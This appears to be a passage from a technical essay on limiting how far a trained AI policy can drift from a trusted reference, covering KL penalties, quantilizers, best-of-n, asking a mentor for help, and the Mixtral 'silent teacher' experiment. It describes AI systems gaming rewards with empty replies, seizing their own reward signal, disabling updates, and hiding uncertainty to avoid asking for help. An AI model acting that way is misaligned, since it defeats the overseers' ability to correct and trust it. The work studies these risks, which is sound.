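KL(P||Q) ≤ (gain in average reward)/β.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 10 nats. In practice, as Beirami and colleagues note, the developer optimises an average over a set of training prompts, so the bound applies to the average divergence over those prompts.

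A penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence, whereas a hard limit caps the divergence itself. The difference can be large when the reward favours a rare output. Suppose a harmful output has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the harmful output once in a million times. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces it 2.2% of the time, with a divergence of 0.19 nats. At β = 0.05, the best policy produces it 99.8% of the time, with a divergence of 13.8 nats. Under a hard limit of 1 nat, the probability would stay below about 9.5% whatever the reward.

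For a given reward, every budget corresponds to some β, but the right β changes with the reward, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A developer who trains with a penalty should therefore measure the divergence after training and base the bound on that. A budget on the average divergence is weaker than the same budget on each prompt, because an average of 0.01 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand. A system that enforces its budget while generating text, like the one He and colleagues built for copyright, can keep to it on every prompt.

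Some combinations of reward and imitation give no such protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers algorithms that pick the single action with the highest weighted sum of reward and imitation. If a demonstrator chooses equally often among a million actions, such an algorithm takes one of them every time, a million times as often as she does. With a continuous range of actions, both the ratio and the possible harm are unbounded.

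### Capping the ratio by construction

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, limits this ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer also pursues a score, but it chooses at random among the better actions of a reference policy. A 1% quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by score, keeps the top ones that together make up 1% of the reference's probability, and draws one of them in proportion to its original probability. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.)

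A 1% quantilizer keeps only the top-scoring 1% of the reference policy's probability mass and makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as it was under the reference. It therefore multiplies the probability of any unsafe event by at most 100. In general, a quantilizer that keeps a share s has a max-divergence of at most ln(1/s) from its reference, which is 4.6 nats for 1%. No policy with the same cap has a higher expected score, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

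Taylor also expressed the cap in terms of costs. For any cost that is never negative, a 1% quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times the reference's. This holds even when the developer doesn't know what the cost is. If a trusted trader causes a crash once in a million trades, a 1% quantilizer based on her trades causes one at most once in 10,000, even if the score doesn't include crashes.

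Carey bounds a quantilizer's true performance by splitting it into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out, and assuming that the hidden part averages at least −k under the demonstrator. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average score minus k/s. With k = 0.01 and s = 1%, the hidden loss is at most 1. If the hidden part can be as high as c, the possible loss increases by (1/s − 1)c, because hidden benefits can mask hidden harm in the demonstrator's average. For a 1% quantilizer with c = 1, the increase is 99. For example, a pharmacist might make some deadly mistakes but save more lives through checks that the score ignores, and a quantilizer could keep the mistakes and drop the checks.

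He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. On all three tasks the quantilizers had better true performance than reinforcement learners that maximised the score. Compared with plain imitation, a 1% quantilizer did clearly better on one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. But Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, and imitation errors can break the cap. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

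Best-of-n sampling is a practical way to get a similar bound. The system draws n outputs from the reference, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. An output can be returned only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The ratio of an output's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference is therefore at most n on every input, however bad the reward model is.

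Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(best-of-n||reference) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Researchers had often quoted this formula as an equality. It is nearly exact when each possible output is very rare, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. If the reference chooses between two outputs equally often, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases. An overestimate is still a valid safety bound. Mroueh and Nitsure extended the result to a broad family of divergences that includes total variation distance and chi-squared. The table compares the two methods when each output of the reference is very rare.

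| Distance from the reference | 1% quantilizer | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| KL(learned‖reference) | 4.61 nats | 3.62 nats |
| Order-2 Rényi divergence | 4.61 nats | 3.92 nats |
| Max-divergence | 4.61 nats | 4.61 nats |

Both policies are almost as far from the reference as possible in total variation distance, but neither can raise the probability of a harm from one in a million under the reference to more than one in 10,000. Best-of-100 is closer to the reference on average because only the highest-scoring outputs become nearly 100 times as likely as they are under the reference.

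The gain in usefulness can be large. A best-of-n output beats a fresh draw from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 100. But an attacker can also draw many outputs and keep the most harmful one. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, 10,000 draws will include at least one harmful response 63% of the time.

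Best-of-n needs n draws for every answer. Developers sometimes avoid the repeated sampling by training a new model on the selected outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2. The new model is trained by imitation, so its bound is again an average over training inputs, and the cap of n no longer applies.

### Correcting the policy as it works

Another option is to keep training the policy while it is in use. It may do badly at first on new kinds of input, but it then learns from them. Christiano identified a setting where this is enough, which he called low-stakes. In this setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long time matters.

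He considered T decisions in a row and set the target that the total utility should be within

O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned model would achieve. The symbol ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can change expected utility, assuming the AI is aligned on all later decisions. The latency k is the number of decisions it takes for new data to affect the model, so data up to decision t can influence decision t + k. O( ) means "up to a constant factor".

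Suppose a decision can lose at most one point, the latency is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the target allows a loss of 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 points. If every harmful decision loses a full point, and the policy otherwise does as well as the aligned model, up to 10% of decisions could be harmful. Over 100 million decisions, the maximum share falls to 1%. The number of decisions that could be harmful still grows, but more slowly than the total.

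Christiano argued that a good enough training objective would make this target achievable. If someone could compute the utility of every output, they could train the model by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the objective. Known theorems then guarantee that training meets the target if the loss is convex, which roughly means shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so these theorems don't apply. Christiano still expected similar behaviour because the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it, and he said contrary evidence would change his mind. He also acknowledged that nobody can compute the true utilities, since the best decision may depend on facts that only emerge years later.

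The assumption of low stakes is essential. Since k√T is at least 1, the target always permits a loss of ρ, the most harm that one decision can do. A pharmacy can tolerate that if the worst outcome is the wrong brand of cough syrup, but not if it is a death. Christiano noted that even when stakes are low, a situation could deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps, none of which people understand.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, rejected the idea that online learning protects against catastrophes. He pointed out that online learning up to step t is equivalent to training on all the earlier steps and then deploying the model at step t. Retraining after a catastrophe may prevent a repetition, but a catastrophe is by definition unrecoverable. He added that online learning may be more dangerous than ordinary training, which usually takes place in a sandbox. Christiano's argument survives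 this objection because it assumes that no decision can cause such a catastrophe. But a developer must establish independently that the stakes are low, for example by giving the system no access to anything irreversible. The stakes would not be low if the system could disable its own updates.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A learner can avoid some catastrophic mistakes by asking for help before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. The agent never learns how risky an action was. It aims to keep its probability of catastrophe across all steps almost as low as the mentor's, while asking on a smaller share of steps as the number of steps grows.

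The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on another, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice there would give by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The constant L limits how quickly advice can become unreliable as that distance grows.

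This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't learn which from advice about other sections. A wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section, where with L = 1 it causes a catastrophe with probability 0.00005. The average over a section is 0.000025. An agent that takes a million steps and asks for help 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11), or one in 77,000, although the mentor never causes one. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows.

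The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite VC dimension together with inputs that are not too concentrated, which means that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. The other is a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, which allows any sequence of inputs. The algorithm works as follows:

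1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor.
2. At each step it uses the weights to propose an action.
3. It finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If that input is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also occasionally asks at random so that the weights stay up to date. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the threshold limits how bad each one can be.

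*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and who also have to earn reward. If the agent takes the action that the mentor took in a similar state, the total variation distance between the resulting distribution over next states and the one that the mentor's own choice would produce is at most L times the distance between the two states. The paper uses this to bound the distance between the states that the agent reaches and those that the mentor would have reached, which makes the mentor a reference policy for the agent's entire period of operation. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent inherits the mentor's risks.

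The guarantees depend heavily on the number of dimensions n needed to describe a situation. Over T steps, the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from constants and some smaller factors. At that rate, with one dimension and a million steps, the agent asks about 3% of the time. With ten dimensions it asks about 53% of the time, and after a trillion steps still about 28%. With a hundred dimensions and a million steps it asks 93% of the time, which is close to constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that initial demonstrations could reduce the number of questions.

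The algorithm also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment that casts doubt on this. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Moving the coin changes very little of the image but may change what the agent should do. The researchers tried several ways of deciding when the agent should ask for help, and some established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random.

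A second objection is that an agent with bad aims would hide its uncertainty and not ask. Plaut accepts that this is likely, but replies that he intends the method as part of training an aligned agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned one after deployment. The guarantee likewise applies only to an agent that follows the algorithm, not to every policy that has the option of asking.

If no mentor is available, the agent can abstain by switching to a safe fallback that earns no reward. Plaut summarises a 2026 result of his with Liaw about an agent whose policy works well in familiar situations but may do worse in less familiar ones. At first, the agent acts only in situations close to the familiar ones, and it abstains wherever it has enough evidence that acting does harm. If the situations are independent draws from one distribution and the reward never changes too abruptly, the average loss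 per step compared with the best possible policy approaches zero. The total loss can still grow with the number of steps, whereas with a mentor the total added risk of catastrophe approaches zero as the planned number of steps increases.

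## When the reference only approximates the benign policy

Training a model with a KL penalty limits the distance between the learned policy π and the reference policy β. The reference imitates a demonstrator τ, whom people trust to avoid the unsafe event, and imitation learning limits the distance between β and τ. The safety claim is usually about τ, so the developer needs a limit on the distance between π and τ.

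Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, as noted earlier for successive versions of a model, so the two limits add up:

TV(π, τ) ≤ TV(π, β) + TV(β, τ).

Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the learned policy π and the benign policy τ is at most the distance between π and the imitation β plus the distance between β and τ. The probability of any event differs between two policies by at most the distance between them. If π is within 0.01 of β, and β is within 0.02 of a pharmacist who never gives a lethal dose, then π gives one at most 3% of the time.

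### The coin that never lands heads

Cohen and colleagues prove this with three coins. The demonstrator's coin, τ, always lands tails. The imitation's coin, β, lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the learned policy's coin, π, is identical to β. KL(τ||β) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, and KL(π||β) is zero, but KL(π||τ) is infinite because π sometimes lands heads and τ never does. The same holds for any positive probability of heads, however small, so no positive bound on the first two divergences implies a finite bound on the third.

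The infinite divergence overstates the danger here, since the learned coin lands heads only once in 200 tosses. The danger comes from letting an optimiser move the learned policy away from the imitation. Suppose heads stands for a lethal dose and the developer allows a divergence of 1 nat. By the two-bin calculation, the learned policy can then give a lethal dose 30% of the time, even though the imitation is only 0.005 nats from a pharmacist who would never give one.

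Splitting the log ratio into two parts shows where the guarantee is lost:

KL(π||τ) = KL(π||β) + average of ln(β/τ) over outputs drawn from π.

The penalty controls the first term, KL(π||β). The second term is the average of ln(β/τ) over the learned policy's outputs, but imitation training reduces the average of ln(τ/β) over the demonstrator's outputs. If an optimiser moves the learned policy towards outputs the demonstrator rarely produces, it moves the policy to where training has corrected the imitation least. If ln(β/τ) were at most c on every output, KL(π||τ) would be at most KL(π||β) + c. That condition is a bound on max-divergence, which a small average loss on recorded choices can't guarantee.

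### Imitating in the safer direction

A record of the demonstrator's choices isn't enough to fix this directly by training the imitation to have a small KL(β||τ) instead. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) explains that the learner can estimate KL(expert||learner) from demonstrations, but KL(learner||expert) requires the expert's probabilities, which the learner can't access.

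A demonstrator that is itself a model can report those probabilities. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study this case, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bounds have the form

KL(student||teacher) ≤ C₁ × (smallest value any candidate achieves) + C₂ × ln(N/δ)/T,

for N candidate students and T training episodes. If the teacher reveals its full distribution at every step, both constants can be proportional to a number B, which limits how far the divergence can be concentrated in a few episodes. If it reveals only the probability of the action taken, and the student generates the episodes, training may need far more data, because the student may never try the actions the teacher prefers. Episodes generated by the teacher avoid this problem.

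Liu and colleagues also show that a common method can fail. The method scores every candidate on episodes from earlier students, so it penalizes a good candidate for mistakes in situations that the candidate would rarely enter. In their example, training can settle permanently on a bad student. Their own algorithm gives less weight to situations that the candidate would rarely enter.

The bounds assume that every candidate student has a finite divergence from the teacher, so if the teacher never does some harmful thing, none of the candidates may do it either. This limits their use for safety, because the theorem can't establish that a student has learned to avoid what its teacher would never do. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) has a similar limitation in its bound for plain copying of recorded choices. The imitator mixes the observed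 frequencies with a fixed distribution over actions, and the bound is infinite if that distribution includes anything the expert never does.

Even success in this direction wouldn't restore the triangle inequality. Suppose the demonstrator τ gives a lethal dose once in a billion prescriptions, the imitation β once in a thousand, and the learned policy π 22% of the time. KL(π||β) is then 1 nat and KL(β||τ) is 0.013 nats, but KL(π||τ) is about 4 nats. Combining the first two divergences is reliable only for harms that the demonstrator never causes, because if both are finite, the learned policy never causes those harms either.

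### Why more data does not close the gap

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows that an idealised imitator can fail to rule out everything the demonstrator would never do, however much data it gets. The imitator is Bayesian. Like the averaging learner in the previous section, it predicts with a weighted average of many models of the demonstrator and updates the weights after each of her choices. Its models are all the programs that could generate such predictions. A program of n bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler models start with more weight. This method is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that no computer can run exactly.

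Suppose such an imitator has watched Anna, the trusted pharmacist, for ten years, and one morning the power fails for the first time. One model of Anna is that she fills prescriptions in her usual way. Another is that she does so until the first power failure and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both models gave the same probability to everything in the ten-year record, so the record can't favour either. The proof makes this argument general:

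1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator, and an event E that has never happened. Write a second program that behaves like the first until E happens and afterwards follows a policy π* with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the reward, the event, a number that fixes how much reward π* must achieve, and some general code for searching through policies.
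3. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first program. Because E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, and the ratio is the same after any amount of data.
4. The same is true of every program the imitator considers. When E happens, models that expect the demonstrator to switch to π* hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives every series of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it, and KL(π*||imitator) is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

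The theorem states a looser limit, Δ/ln 2, which is about twice as large. Either way, the limit covers everything the agent does from E onwards, however long that is. An agent can imitate the demonstrator until E, which adds no KL divergence, and then follow π* indefinitely while staying within the limit. A stricter distance measure would not help, because step 5 limits the log ratio on every series of actions, and so limits max-divergence as well as KL.

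This doesn't contradict the averaging learner's guarantee. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator assigns about one millionth of its weight to the switch, which adds about 0.000001 nats to KL(demonstrator||imitator). The imitation is very good by that measure, but the same weight puts π* within 13.9 nats of the imitator.

More data only uses up simple events. After a thousand power failures, for example, an agent would have to wait for some other event that has never happened before. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event that the clock reaches step T, which is simple when T has a short description, as some enormous numbers such as 10¹⁰⁰ do. Such events may be extremely far apart, so the more practical argument is their comparison with self-driving cars,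 which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem proves only that a high-reward policy lies close to the imitator. This is dangerous only if high reward goes with bad outcomes, for example because the agent can get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal, and if the agent is capable enough to find such a policy. The danger also depends heavily on Δ. If the extra code takes 50 bytes, the limit is 277 nats, so the theorem gives no reason to worry about a total budget of 20 nats. It does give reason to worry about budgets that grow with use, since an allowance of 0.01 nats per token reaches 277 nats after about 28,000 tokens.

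### The Mixtral experiment

To see whether anything similar happens at small budgets, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model, without this training, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference. A separate model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens.

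The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to do so kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a policy that mixes its proposed distribution for each token with the base model's, in whatever proportion keeps the conversation within a total KL budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the rest.

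The agents learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and the student tends to stop replying when the teacher does. With 20 nats, the agent could establish mutual silence and then switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it used almost all 10 trying to reach the same state. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds very little divergence.

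GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent with the larger budget in each pair, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

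Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the average allowance per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They conclude that developers should think about the total divergence of a conversation, not the divergence per token.

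Cohen and colleagues think the silent teacher shows that the agent is further from real people than from the base model. They reason that e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and that surely fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They didn't count such conversations in the training data, and the inference is sound only for an agent that is nearly always silent. An agent that falls silent in half of its conversations is more than 10 nats from real people only if they do so in fewer than about one in 1.9 billion. The conclusion is plausible for the 20-nat agents, which are almost completely silent, though their larger budget also means a larger distance to exceed.

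The experiment has other limits. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theory's link between high reward and simplicity. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the authors consider both the model and the training too weak to show the full failure. The harm they observed was that the teacher would probably seem condescending. The experiment did show an optimiser incurring a one-time penalty to redirect an imitation into a simple pattern, which is the mechanism in the proof.

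A LessWrong commenter on Cohen and colleagues' paper compared the result to adversarial images, where a small change to a picture fools a classifier, and suggested also applying the KL penalty to summaries of the conversation. This adds no protection if the reference summaries come from the same base model's conversations, because summarising can't increase the divergence, which the KL budget already limits. It might help with a separate reference fitted to summaries of real conversations, since "the teacher said nothing" would be unusual among them.

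### The pessimistic imitator

The Bayesian imitator averages over its models, so if one plausible model assigns some probability to the demonstrator doing something terrible, the imitator does too, and the optimiser can amplify that probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that instead gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator requests an action from the demonstrator.

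Suppose two models of the pharmacist remain plausible for some prescription.

| | Generic drug | Branded drug | Lethal dose | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 80% | 19% | 1% | – |
| Average with equal weights | 85% | 14.5% | 0.5% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If Model 1 is the true one, the averaging imitator has left an opening for an optimiser and the pessimistic imitator has not.

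A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α = 0.01 and the weights are 0.7, 0.25, 0.049 and 0.001, it keeps the first three.

Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the reference for reinforcement learning, and the proof that it works is short. Let ν be the pessimistic imitator and suppose the true model of the demonstrator, τ, is among the plausible ones. Since ν takes the minimum, ν(y) ≤ τ(y) for every action y. Therefore ln[π(y)/ν(y)] ≥ ln[π(y)/τ(y)], and averaging over the learned policy's actions gives

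KL(π||ν) ≥ KL(π||τ).

Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is thus within b nats of the demonstrator. This bound doesn't need the triangle inequality, because the imitator can only underestimate the demonstrator's action probabilities. If the demonstrator never takes an action, neither does the imitator, and a policy that takes it is infinitely far from both. The same argument works for max-divergence and chi-squared divergence.

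The learned policy must also be allowed to ask for help, for the reasons given in the discussion of overly cautious references. In the pharmacy example, a policy that never asks must raise the imitator's probabilities by a factor of 1/0.9, which puts it 0.105 nats from the imitator. If the plausible models agreed on only 1% of the probability, acting every time would put the policy at least 4.6 nats away. The copyright construction of Vyas and colleagues also takes the lower of two probabilities, but it then rescales the result, which can push a probability back above the demonstrator's.

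The proof depends on the true model staying among the plausible ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that it always does with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million, α must be one in 100 million to make this 99%. A smaller α is safer but keeps more models in play, and then they disagree more often. For the probability θ of asking at each step, the guarantee is

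expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A finite sum of cubes means that requests become rarer, though they may never stop. For example, if θ falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the imitator asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

However, with ten actions and the values of w and α above, the limit is about 2.4 × 10³², so an imitator could ask at every step for any practical lifetime without exceeding it. Starting with a long run of demonstrations should help by raising the true model's weight, but even with w = 1/2 and α = 0.005, the limit is 4.8 billion.

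Actual performance can be far better than the theorem guarantees. In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had an imitator learn to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. It chose among about half a million models of the employee who normally did this, and a client would quit if there was strong evidence that the recommendations reflected somebody else's taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, or on about 4% of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit. If the models started with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this case is about 10⁵⁰.

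That example works because the models are few and simple and one of them is exactly right. Nobody can list every plausible model of a real person, and α is hard to set without knowing the weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no experiments on their remedy because a tractable approximation was an open problem. In their 2025 conference version, they still call it a theoretical alternative. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained networks might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same text may all miss the same possibilities. They also give almost every output a probability above zero, so even the lowest probability that any of them gives to something the demonstrator would never do is too high for the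 proof.

Another objection in the LessWrong discussion was that the plan seems to work only until somebody wants an AI to do something no demonstrator could. One reply was that wherever people can extrapolate reward to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The counterargument was that reward may extrapolate further than behaviour, since a person might reasonably reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it took some steps they wouldn't take themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that the constraint may limit superhuman performance and aim for "decently-superhuman" results.

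A learned policy has some room to improve on the reference under a limit on KL divergence. Suppose a chess player is equally likely to choose any of four reasonable moves at every turn. A policy that always picks the best of the four diverges from hers by ln 4 = 1.39 nats per move, or 55 nats over 40 moves. It would probably play much better than she does, using only moves she might make. A limit of 20 nats would allow this for only 14 moves. No finite limit allows a strategy that requires a move she would never consider.

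### A reference that moves

So far the reference has stayed fixed during training, but developers sometimes replace it partway through. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow requests) but can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy because, in long training runs, the KL term came to dominate the objective and the policy almost stopped improving. Some other groups had argued for dropping the KL penalty altogether when training models to reason. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes its reference at regular intervals, to prevent any single large change while a model learns to give shorter answers.

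After each reset, the penalty no longer counts the distance the policy has already moved from the original reference. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, one round of training multiplies the reference's probabilities by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is now the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the optimum each time, i rounds with resets multiply the original probabilities by e^(ir/β), which is the same as keeping the original reference and dividing β by i. In the previous section's example of a rewarded harm that the reference produced once in a million times, the best policy produced it 2.2% of the time at a strength of 0.1 and 99.8% at 0.05. A single reset at a strength of 0.1 has the same effect as halving the strength, so it raises the rate from 2.2% to 99.8%.

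Because real training doesn't reach the optimum, resets can have advantages. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that divides the penalty by i while keeping the original reference. The schedule did better than a fixed penalty, and resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate. That is a reason to expect a better average result, but it doesn't limit the distance from the original model.

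The KL divergence between the first and last policies in a series of small steps can be much larger than the sum of the steps' divergences. Consider policies that choose a number, such as a dose, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Moving the mean by m gives a divergence of m²/2, by the standard formula that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) start from in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*. A step of 0.1 nats therefore moves the mean by 0.447. Twenty such steps in the same direction move it by 8.94, so the divergence from the original policy is 8.94²/2 = 40 nats, although the steps' divergences sum to only 2. The original policy chooses a dose more than six standard deviations above its mean about once in a billion times, while the final policy chooses a dose that high 99.8% of the time.

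The factor of 20 arises because the divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. Steps in random directions would partly cancel, but if the same change keeps raising the reward, every step goes in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that normal distributions obey a relaxed triangle inequality. If two successive divergences ε₁ and ε₂ are small, the divergence from start to end is at most about 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), in any number of dimensions. For two steps of 0.1 nats this bound is roughly 0.8 nats, compared with 0.4 for the steps above. The coin example shows that no such inequality holds for distributions in general. Max-divergence grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so 20 steps of 0.1 nats give at most 2 nats.

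A developer can let the reference move during training and still measure divergence from the original model. This measurement has to be added, because the training log by default records only the divergence from the moving reference. In the example with normal distributions, the logged divergence would stay at or below 0.1 nats throughout training, while the divergence from the original model rose to 40.

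## Estimating the distance from samples

A developer can't compare a trained model with the original on every possible output, so they have to estimate the distance between the two from a sample. If the developer can compute both policies' output probabilities, a few thousand draws often give a good estimate of total variation distance or KL divergence, but no number of draws gives an upper limit on max-divergence. Without a benign policy to compare with, the developer can only count failures, and ruling out a rare harm then takes millions of trials.

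### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the sum of P(y) − Q(y) over the outputs that the learned policy P favours more than the reference Q does. Dividing each term by P(y) and multiplying by it again turns the sum into an average over the learned policy's own outputs:

TV(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)) over y drawn from P.

The developer therefore samples outputs from P, computes each one's probability under both policies, and averages the resulting values. In the earlier example, the learned pharmacist gives the generic drug 80% of the time and the branded one 20%, while her reference gives them 90% and 10%. Each generic package counts as 0, because its probability is higher under the reference, and each branded one counts as 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. As the number of samples grows, the average approaches 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is the distance.

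Every term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. It limits the probability that the average of n independent draws is wrong by t or more to 2e^(−2nt²). For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence,

n = ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

The 18,400 draws needed don't depend on how many outputs or inputs are possible. If the developer draws a fresh prompt for each output, 18,400 draws also estimate the average distance over the distribution of prompts. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws, or 1.84 million. Fewer draws are needed when the distance is small, because the terms vary less. For a distance of about 0.01, about 38,000 draws give an error of 0.001.

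For a language model, P(y) is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. The token probabilities must come from the policy as people will use it, including its sampling temperature. Many systems sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so probabilities computed at another temperature belong to a different policy.

### KL divergence

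The plain estimator of KL(P||Q) is the average of ln[P(y)/Q(y)] over draws from P. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but single terms can be negative and vary widely. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, described a lower-variance substitute in a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). It averages half the squared log ratio, which is slightly biased when the policies are close. He also looked for an unbiased estimator with equally low variance, and the one that many training libraries took from his post adds a correction to the log ratio:

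ln[P(y)/Q(y)] + Q(y)/P(y) − 1.

The correction Q/P − 1 averages zero under P, so adding it doesn't change the expected value. It tends to be high when the log ratio is low, so the two partly cancel, and their sum is never negative. The table shows the results of the three estimators for the two pharmacists.

| Estimator | Generic drug | Branded drug | Average | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
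| Log ratio | −0.118 | 0.693 | 0.044 | 0.324 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 0.007 | 0.240 | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| Log ratio with correction | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.044 | 0.074 |

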